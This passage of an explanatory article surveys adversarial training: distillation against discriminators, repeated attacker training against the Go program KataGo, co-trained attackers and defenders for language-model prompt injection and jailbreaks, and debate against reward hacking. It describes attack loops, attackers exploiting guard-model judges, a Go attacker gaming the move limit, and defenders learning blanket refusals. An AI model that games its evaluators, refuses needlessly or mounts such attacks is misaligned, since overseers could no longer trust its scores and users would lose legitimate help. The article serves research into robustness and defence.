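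Arora and colleagues trained a mixture of several generators and discriminators at the same time. A single pair may have no equilibrium, but they prove that a large enough mixture of generators comes close to equilibrium. They also ran an experiment on small images, using a score computed with an image classifier, which is itself a learned evaluator. Five generators and five discriminators scored 7.72, compared with 7.16 for one pair and 7.34 for one pair with about as many parameters as all five pairs combined.

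Training against past opponents can also hold progress back. In a predator-and-prey experiment that Miconi and Channon describe, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano found that a hall of fame produced steadier progress against ancestors, but in some conditions the resulting players lost to players evolved without one. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) reports Nolfi and Floreano's explanation that a growing hall of fame may favour strategies that beat past opponents over strategies that beat current ones.

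### Discriminators for language models

Before freezing the discriminator, Chi and colleagues trained the student on responses from its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, then trained the discriminator on that student's outputs for two epochs, or passes through the data. The frozen discriminator still failed after about 300 steps. It rewarded longer and longer answers, as we would expect if it kept rewarding a difference that had already disappeared.

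Joint training prevented this runaway growth, but response lengths still drifted. On the main test set, the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, averaged 329 tokens per response. The jointly trained 14-billion-parameter student began at 322 and ended at 439, about a third longer than the teacher, and the other four students also ended up longer than the teacher. The lengths would match at equilibrium, so these students were stable but had not reached equilibrium.

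Joint training also worked best when the two models were evenly matched. For the scores below, OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each response against a reference answer it wrote itself, and 50 means equal marks. "Warm-up" is initial training on the teacher's responses before joint training begins.

| Training | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's responses, no discriminator | 47.5 | 49.2 |
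| Discriminator the same size as the student | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Discriminator about twice the student's size | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| Same size, no warm-up for the student | not tested | 49.7 |
| Same size, no warm-up for the discriminator | not tested | 49.0 |

A larger discriminator made the results worse here, even though it should be better at noticing what a student leaves out. Chi and colleagues attribute the results to the balance between the discriminator and the student. Without a warm-up, for example, the student's responses are so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator separates them easily. The training algorithm rescales scores within each group of responses, so the signal can't shrink when the discriminator is far ahead. It can become less informative, though, if every response in the group is obviously the student's and the remaining score differences are mostly noise.

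Ma and colleagues added a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons to this method. Each comparison contains a prompt, the teacher's response and an old student response. At each step, half of the discriminator's training batch comes from this pool, while the student still learns only from its new responses. The idea resembles pooling preference data across rounds of retraining, but the pool holds only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, and the adversarial training lasts 748 steps. It therefore can't protect against an exploit that last appeared hundreds of steps ago.

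They illustrate its effect with the same two answers as before. The teacher gives A and B with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current student gives them with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal gap between their scores is

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

Suppose recent students gave each answer half the time. A half-and-half mixture of old and new responses then contains A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65, and the gap becomes

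log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01

The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on any one snapshot of the student. With only two possible scores, this wouldn't change the student's update, because rescaling makes the gap between them the same size either way. The pool matters when there are three or more kinds of response and it changes some of the gaps between their scores more than others.

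Ma and colleagues describe such a case, in which a student switches from made-up answers to refusals. With some illustrative numbers, suppose that 79% of its older responses were made up and 1% were refusals, and that these shares have now swapped:

| Response | Teacher | Current student | Half current, half old | Score from current responses | Score with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 20% | 20% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
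| Made up | 5% | 1% | 40% | 1.61 | −2.08 |
| Refusal | 5% | 79% | 40% | −2.76 | −2.08 |

An ideal discriminator trained only on current responses gives made-up answers the highest score, because the student now produces them less often than the teacher does. A large update could then make the student start making up answers again. If the discriminator is trained on the pool, correct answers score highest and both faults score low.

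The pool also introduces a bias. If the student in the two-answer example reached the teacher's 80% while the old responses were still evenly split, the gap would be 0.77 instead of zero, and training would push the student past its target. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes rewards more accurate only if it reduces random error by more than it adds in bias. A short memory limits this bias, because the pool soon reflects the student's current responses.

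They tested the method on two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using four sets of chat prompts and three judges not used in training. The pool improved the score in all 24 combinations of student, prompt set and judge. The average gain over training on current responses alone was between 1.0 and 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. That is equivalent to roughly a quarter to half a mark out of ten, where the reference answer gets 8. The 24 results are not independent, since they share prompts and judging instructions, and the judges could share a weakness.

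Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the current student's. In one run, this accuracy fell below 50% at six of the 748 steps without the pool and at one step with it. Below 50%, the discriminator scores the student's response higher more often than not, so its rewards may push the student in the wrong direction. The drop from six steps to one is weak evidence on its own because it comes from a single run. Average accuracy was about 90% with or without the pool, compared with 50% at equilibrium, so these students also improved while remaining easy to tell from their teacher.

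### The ceiling on imitation

The reference source stabilises this race but also limits it. With an ideal discriminator, the game's only equilibrium is for the student to copy the source exactly, including its mistakes. In the two-answer example, suppose A is correct and the student comes to choose it 90% of the time, while its teacher chooses it only 80% of the time. The ideal discriminator now scores wrong answers 0.81 points higher than right ones, because a wrong answer is more likely to have come from the teacher. It would similarly penalise a student that became better than its teacher at resisting manipulation.

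Chi and colleagues' best student seems to have gone slightly past this ceiling. On the main test set, scored by GPT-4o, the 14-billion-parameter student got 52.1 and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, got 51.7. The student was also ahead on the other three sets. A student that hasn't reached equilibrium can outscore its teacher by concentrating on the teacher's better responses. But the student's answers were also longer, which may have raised its GPT-4o scores, and the researchers had chosen the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable lengths. Human annotators preferred the jointly trained students in most comparisons, but those comparisons were with the original models and with students trained by plain imitation, not with the teacher.

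## Nine rounds of attack and defence in the game of Go

A student trained against a discriminator can do little better than match its teacher, but a game has no teacher to copy. Its rules also decide who wins, so wrong labels can't mislead either side. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a Go program becomes robust when researchers repeatedly train an attacker to beat it and then train the program to resist.

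### Why Go is a favourable test

The program was KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. It learned by playing against copies of itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

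That superiority has limits. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. But Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

Go also limits the attacker to legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can send it almost any text. Because one side's gain in Go is always the other's loss, playing well and resisting attack don't conflict in principle.

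The final score is ground truth only for a finished game. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained learned to prolong games to the 900-move limit, when the training software scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued. At one point, 59% of its games reached the limit. Counting those games as losses cut the share to 22%, and a heavier penalty cut it to zero.

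### The cyclic weakness

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. Surrounding a group is therefore usually a good way to capture it.

The cyclic attack exploits this. The attacker places a small group where the program can surround it, and the program does so with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. The program could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which is also short of empty points, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that the program still estimates a high chance of winning even many moves after its position is lost.

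Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this attack by training a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary can query the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, but has no access to its weights. It learns only from its own moves. At first the victim uses very little search, and the researchers increase the amount whenever the adversary wins often enough, usually 75% of games.

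The original adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. Training the adversary took about 10% as much computation as training KataGo. It nevertheless loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting some of the program's self-play games from hand-made cyclic positions. The share was 0.08% in December 2022 and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to zero. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that adversary against the defended program, and its win rate rose to as much as 92% with only a slight change of strategy.

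More search helped the defended program, but new adversaries still won many games at 4,096 visits:

| KataGo network | Training on cyclic positions | Newest adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |

The researchers trained each adversary differently, so the rise after May 2023 doesn't mean that KataGo was getting weaker. But it shows that more than a year of repairs hadn't fixed the vulnerability.

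The May 2024 network also shows how narrow each repair was. In February 2024, Wu began training on positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network, and that adversary's win rate then dropped from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an older cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), and the new version won 75% of games. The ring in its attack was larger and more oblong. Even against the network at 65,536 visits, it won 56%.

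They also found a separate weakness. A "gift" adversary got the December network to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when the victim searched more. After Wu added examples, the attack won none of 200 games.

### The nine rounds

Each of these repairs worked against the attack it targeted, so Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

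1. They trained the victim until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising. The victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.
2. They froze the victim and trained the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games or had used its share of the computing budget.

At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, although few reached 100%. Tseng and colleagues then played the victims and adversaries from all rounds against each other. With at least 16 visits, a victim typically beat every adversary from earlier rounds, and adversaries generally beat victims from earlier rounds.

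The matrix therefore shows little sign of the cycling and forgetting that can occur in such races. One likely reason is that the victim's training data still included games from every earlier round, though the researchers hadn't planned this. Anyone who looked only at the final victim's results against the nine adversaries it had trained on, the original and the first eight from the race, would have judged the race a success.

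### Adversaries the final victim had not met

The ninth adversary was trained against the final victim, which received no further training. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two validation adversaries that had never played the earlier victims. One is close to a fresh adversary. It started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before that program had learned the cyclic attack. The other started from the finished original. Both learned new cyclic attacks:

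| Adversary | GPU-days, including its starting network | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started before the cyclic attack | 1,401 | 81% | 4% |
| Started from the original adversary | 2,434 | 91% | 5% |
| Ninth adversary in the race | 7,337 | not reported | 59% |

The attack's 1,401 GPU-days are just under 5% of the computation that went into producing the final victim, but most of that total was KataGo's ordinary training. The attack used about a fifth as much computation as the race alone, including the original adversary.

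The race made attacks harder only when the victim searched heavily. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days and won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary took more than three times as much computation and won only 59% against the final victim. At 256 visits, the adversary that started from the early version needed only about 500 GPU-days to win over 60% of games. It reached that rate sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the undefended network.

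The 4% and 5% do not prove safety at 4,096 visits. Both validation adversaries had stopped improving, but the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against heavy search. The ninth adversary shows that such strategies still existed.

The defence also reduced ordinary playing strength. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of ordinary strength and simplified parts of KataGo's training, so the adversarial games may not account for the whole drop.

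### A different kind of network

The weakness may have come from the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points and passes it across the board one layer at a time. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

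Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images, only on its own self-play games. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A fine-tuned cyclic adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which amateurs can beat and which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

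This makes convolution an unlikely cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The test is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer was trained only briefly, for 563 GPU-days. Fine-tuning the adversary took another 409 GPU-days.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which significantly reduced the original cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70%. But resisting a known adversary is a much easier test, which KataGo had also passed after training on hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable.

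### Why the defences did not generalise

The adversaries in the nine rounds all used variations of the cyclic attack. Some built a large group inside the ring and others a very small one. Some set up the inner group first, while others first claimed the territory around it and let the victim come in. To a human player, these differences are minor. Someone who knows how to beat one variation could almost certainly beat them all, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could find the right defence virtually every time. The victims, however, had to learn to defend against each variation more or less separately.

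Wu discussed the reasons in an interview that Go Magic, a Go website, published in March 2026. A group is permanently safe if it has two secure empty spaces, called eyes. Players can usually tell whether an eye is secure by checking how many of its corner points the opponent controls, but this rule of thumb fails for groups that form a ring. Wu thinks neural networks rely on similar patterns, which work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. People can also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand once someone explains it.

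Rings are rare in self-play, so a network gets little practice with them. Self-play can also keep them rare. If both copies of a program wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will attack it, and the mistake never loses them a game. The program is then stuck in a local equilibrium, where its strategy works well against itself but not against other opponents. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause because they found the weakness in both kinds of network, but they didn't test it by training a comparable program without self-play.

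Too little practice can't be the whole explanation, though. In the nine rounds, almost a fifth of the victims' games were against adversaries that used rings. The victims learned to beat those adversaries but generalised too little from the games, and still lost to new variations. Better labels wouldn't have helped, because each game was already labelled with the correct result.

### Would more rounds have worked?

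Arguably, the race simply ended too soon. All nine rounds of victim training took 282 GPU-days, about 1% of the compute used to train the original network. The adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the victims, and the researchers stopped when they ran out of computing budget. Several rounds also gave the victim poor practice. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries rarely won once their victims had 16 visits or more, possibly because their training got stuck on a weak version of the attack. And since each adversary continued from the previous one, the victim never faced a wide range of attackers.

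At an average of about 600 GPU-days per round, 90 rounds would take 54,000 GPU-days. That is two and a half times the compute used to train the original network, which is a lot but still feasible.

Whether more rounds of training would be enough depends on how much learning to resist one attack helps against others. Suppose cyclic attacks differ in ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 variations. If each round teaches the victim to resist only the variation it meets, 934 remain after 90 rounds. If each round removes half of the remaining variations, only two remain after nine. The adversaries' repeated success suggests that KataGo is closer to the first case. Wu also describes a "combinatorial explosion" of possible fights between groups, in which some unusual combination will always remain.

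Training against more varied attackers might help more than adding rounds of the same kind. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to generate attacks and training against a population of strategies instead of a single opponent. They also cite DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego with a method designed to approach an equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the player. These are plausible alternatives to the procedure they tested, but success in Stratego doesn't show that the method would remove the cyclic weakness in Go.

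### What has changed since 2024

In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, thanks to added training examples. But Wu called the underlying research problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position. The main program continued to receive fixes for blind spots through 2025 as routine maintenance. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, one strong network, trained by users in late 2024, may lack some of these fixes.

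KataGo has also moved to transformers. According to the update log on its training site, the first official version to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, according to the log, but it contains no results of tests against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the new architecture alone to remove the weakness. The new networks may still be harder to beat than the transformer in that experiment, which trained only briefly and without cyclic examples. Testing this would require training a new adversary against them, because good results against the old attacks would mostly show that the repairs had worked.

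## Attackers and defenders trained together in language models

A program or another model has to decide whether an attack on a language model worked, unlike in Go, where the rules determine who won. Several groups have still trained attackers and defenders against each other, and OpenAI now uses attacks produced this way to train the models it releases.

### The training loop

OpenAI announced its attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. It specialises in prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues trained it by repeating these steps:

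1. The training system picks a task for the defender, such as answering a question by searching a set of files. It also picks a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak private data.
2. The attacker writes text for one place in the material that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version.
3. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
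4. The defender reads the material, including the attack, and carries on with its task.
5. The attacker earns reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting and for finishing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules keep the attacks realistic. For example, the attacker can change one email or web page, but not a file containing the user's instructions to the agent.

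Two academic systems apply a similar loop to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use two separate models because they expect the opposing goals to produce conflicting updates in a single model. In both systems, the attacker rewrites a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and the defender responds. A guard model, which is a language model trained to recognise harmful text and refusals, provides the score.

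### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In MAGIC, the attacker first writes a prompt a, and the defender then gives a response d. Their rewards are r_A(a, d) and r_D(a, d), and a response counts as safe if r_D is at least zero. Wen and colleagues define an equilibrium by two conditions:

- For every possible prompt, the defender's responses earn the highest average r_D that any way of responding to that prompt could earn.
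- The attacker's prompts earn the highest average r_A that any prompts could earn against this defender.

Game theorists call this a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium. Wen and colleagues prove that, once training reaches it, every response the defender might give to any prompt is safe. They assume that each prompt has at least one response, such as a refusal, with a reward of zero or more. The best available reward for each prompt is therefore at least zero. A defender with the highest possible average reward must always give responses that earn this best reward, because any chance of a worse response would lower the average.

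This proof never uses the second condition. The guarantee comes entirely from assuming that the defender gives the best possible response to every prompt, including prompts that no attacker has tried. In practice, the defender can train only on the prompts the attacker finds. The theorem also defines "safe" by the reward, so a harmful response that the guard model approves would satisfy it.

Self-RedTeam has a similar theorem, but Wen and colleagues argue that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. For example, a defender that gives a harmful response, worth −1, 1% of the time and otherwise earns 0.5 still averages 0.485, which is above zero.

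Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by training the defender and the attacker in turn, freezing one while they train the other. When they tested attackers and defenders from different stages against each other, the attacker improved early on, the defender adapted, and the results then levelled off. They interpret this as an equilibrium, but the results would also level off if the attacker had got stuck, as seems to have happened in several rounds of the Go race.

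### Why the opponents need to vary

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red's predecessors against a single defender. These attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Once they found one that worked, training did little to push them toward others.

An attack that beats only one defender earns less reward when the attacker trains against many. Suppose an attack beats one defender 90% of the time and never beats eight others. Its average reward is 0.9 against the first defender alone, but only 0.1 against all nine. To do better, the attacker has to learn how the defenders differ. When OpenAI trained an early version of its attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one defender often failed on the others, which suggests that it had learned to tailor them.

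For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a range of models up to and including GPT-5.5. The older models played a similar role to the pools of past opponents in earlier competitive training. OpenAI also varied the setting by adding a place for an attack to its ordinary training tasks, including web browsing, email and coding. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest safety training run any developer had publicly described.

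The resulting attacker also works well on tasks it wasn't trained on. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also achieved all three assigned goals against a real vending-machine agent built by another company, Andon Labs, and deployed in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

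Attackers also seem to need defenders that keep learning. Liu, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. OpenAI likewise found that attackers trained against frozen defenders became narrower and did worse against unfamiliar models.

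It is less clear how much defenders gain from an attacker that keeps learning. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions below also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities:

| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak attacks | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest attacks | Harmless requests answered |
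|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 74.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 12.2% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.9% |

Self-play gave the better defence on both sets of attacks, with slightly more unwanted refusals. But the fixed prompts seem to have been undisguised requests. The self-play model therefore had two advantages: it practised on disguised requests, and the disguises changed as it learned.

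OpenAI's comparison has a similar problem. Its defenders became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning. The frozen attackers were language models instructed to attack but not trained to do so, so they were probably weaker from the start.

In a cleaner test in MAGIC, Wen and colleagues trained an attacker on example attacks and then froze it while the defender learned. The resulting defender gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for a defender from the full race, so it was more robust by this measure. However, the defender from the full race answered harmless requests more often.

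### Penalising needless refusals

A defender can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. MAGIC discourages this with two rewards, one for avoiding harmful responses and one for refusing only when it should. The table sets the size of each reward to 1:

| Request | Defender's response | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
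| Harmless | gives a harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A defender that refused everything would get a perfect score if the harm reward were the only one. With both rewards and an equal mix of requests, that defender averages 1, while one that tells the two kinds of request apart averages 2.

The attacker's reward for the exchange is the defender's total with the sign reversed. It therefore gains from finding harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses, as well as from finding successful jailbreaks. This may explain why the full race caused fewer needless refusals than the frozen attacker did:

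| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers to attacks | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full race | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The model trained without an attacker answered nearly all of the harmless requests from XSTest, which are mostly short questions that sound dangerous but aren't. It answered only half of those from WildJailbreak, which are worded like jailbreaks, so a single test of refusals can miss a serious problem. The guard model that supplied the training rewards also scored these results, so some of the differences may reflect its mistakes.

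*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, a system that leaves the protected model unchanged and trains a small second model, the defender, to write a short safety instruction before each prompt. A defender rewarded only for safe responses to harmful requests could learn to write the same refusal instruction every time, so EvoSafety also trains it on school mathematics problems, where it earns reward only if the protected model still gets the right answer.

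This check is unusually reliable because the problems have an answer key. But mathematics problems don't resemble harmful requests, so a defender could pass the check and still block a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. EvoSafety's main tests of harmless inputs have the same limitation because they used mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

### When an attack succeeds only according to the judge

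Attackers can exploit evaluators too. In an early version of EvoSafety, the attacker earned reward whenever a guard model marked the target's response as unsafe. Its reward kept rising, but its prompts gradually stopped making the original request. In one case, the original request was for someone's social security number, but the attacker's prompt contained only rules for formatting a response. It still earned a high reward from the guard model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker overfitting to the guard model.

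False successes also harm the defender, because training penalises it for responding properly to a harmless prompt when the guard model marks that response as unsafe. The two sides can then appear closely matched while neither learns anything about real attacks.

Zhang and colleagues added a check on the attacker's prompt. If R is the guard model's score, the new reward is

attacker's reward = R if the prompt is similar enough to the original request, and 0 otherwise

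They also had a second judge, GPT-4.1, score the final attacker, which had trained with this check. Averaged over five target models, the attacker succeeded 92.8% of the time according to the guard model and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1. Against GPT-5.1, the figures were 80.5% and 59.5%. The 21-point gap could mean that the attacker was still exploiting the guard model. But the gap was even wider, 71% to 33%, for an older attack method that had never trained against the guard model, so the guard model may have a stricter standard for what counts as safe.

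Self-RedTeam rewards its attacker for keeping the intent of the original request, but this alone wasn't always enough. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the original request's status as harmful or harmless. The attacker could apparently gain more reward by changing the request than it lost from the penalty for doing so.

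Prompt injection allows more reliable checks. If the defender's instructions forbid it from revealing a PIN, a program can search the response for the PIN. But a program can also check the wrong thing. One of OpenAI's tasks told the defender not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

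Jailbreaks are harder to score, because what counts as harmful help is partly a matter of judgement. In training, OpenAI uses written criteria to score how close a response comes to the most harmful possible answer. It rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to rework it, since the response would give the attacker nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so OpenAI's strongest results are on prompt injection, where outcomes are clearest.

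### Attackers from outside the race

A defender's results against the attacker it trained with are weak evidence of how well it will do against other attackers. Both academic groups therefore tested their models with automated attack methods that were not used in training.

On WildGuardTest's fixed set of attacks, MAGIC reduced the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. Wen and colleagues then ran five automated methods that search for attacks on the specific model being tested, with GPT-4o as the judge. These methods succeeded on 44% to 75% of harmful requests before training and 11% to 55% after. All five became less successful, but the trained model was still much more vulnerable to them than to the fixed attacks.

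A separate method attacked the model over several turns of conversation, using ten different plans for each harmful request. MAGIC reduced the success rate of individual attempts from 50.7% to 43.0%. But an attacker who tried all ten plans would still have succeeded on 85.4% of the requests, down from 94.9%.

Self-RedTeam had similar results. The multi-turn method's success rate fell from 88% to 80% of requests against Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 76% to 66% against the 14-billion-parameter one. The success rates of two single-turn methods fell by between 38% and 51% of their original values. Judges that weren't used for training rewards scored all these tests, so the improvements don't depend on the original guard model.

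### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors in training each main model since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 was the first to train on attacks from GPT-Red itself. OpenAI trained GPT-Red first, then included its attacks among GPT-5.6's training tasks, so GPT-5.6 wasn't one of the defenders in the race. The race therefore continues across model generations, with each new attacker learning from earlier models.

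Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a type of task withheld from training | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Red-teaming exercise on new scenarios | GPT-Red, testing drafts on GPT-5.6 | fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Archive from the 2025 competition | people, before GPT-5.6 existed | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them |

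For the first test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. The results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of known attacks. Many strong attacks still worked, although the researchers note that labelling errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score.

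The red-teaming exercise is harder in one respect, because GPT-Red could adapt each attack to GPT-5.6. It also left out the other safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, so the same attacks should succeed less often in practice. But the 4% figure is an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but repeating them can still raise the success rate considerably. In MAGIC's multi-turn test, single attempts succeeded 43% of the time, while ten attempts succeeded at least once for 85.4% of requests. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been 99.6%.

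GPT-Red also supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 had trained on. It can write new attacks for each target, but it may keep returning to the kinds GPT-5.6 has already trained against, so a very different attacker could do better. GPT-5.6's largest reported gain was on one of these kinds, where it resisted 95.9% of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Those attacks came from a trained attacker that specialised in them.

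The human attacks avoid this problem, since people wrote them independently of GPT-Red. But those people could not respond to GPT-5.6's defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that attacks adapted to each target had defeated twelve published defences. The archive of human attacks also left little room for improvement, because human attackers had already failed against GPT-5.1 in 87% of the scenarios.

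The most informative test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it, preferably from a different starting model. GPT-Red's training included no defender later than GPT-5.5, so its results can't show what an attacker could learn from long practice against GPT-5.6. In Go, the final program beat the attackers it had trained against, but it lost most of its games to newly trained attackers when it searched only moderately.

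OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that independent testing is still needed and that the percentages measure success in OpenAI's test settings, not the chance of a breach in a real product. The competition archive comes closest to outside evidence, because OpenAI didn't write the attacks. A new competition against GPT-5.6 or a later model would let people adapt their attacks to it.

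## A trained critic arguing before a weaker judge

OpenAI's attacker gives a policy harder material to read. An opponent can instead read the policy's finished answer and tell the judge what is wrong with it. The judge stays frozen and keeps its weaknesses, but it receives objections it might not have produced itself. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this training method in 2018 and called it debate. They hoped that a weak judge could supervise a stronger model, because a flaw is easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out.

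In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking in a language model.

### How the game works

One model plays both roles, the solver and the critic. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The solver reads a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
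3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward r is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If the solver wins six votes out of eight, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The trained model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In debate training, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key only to measure the results.

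After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. The critic therefore matters only through its effect on the solver's rewards. What the solver learns depends on how much better right answers do than wrong ones:

reward for being right = share of right answers that win − share of wrong answers that win

Take the judge from the first section, which passed 90% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers with a confident "verification". The other two rows use invented numbers for two kinds of critic:

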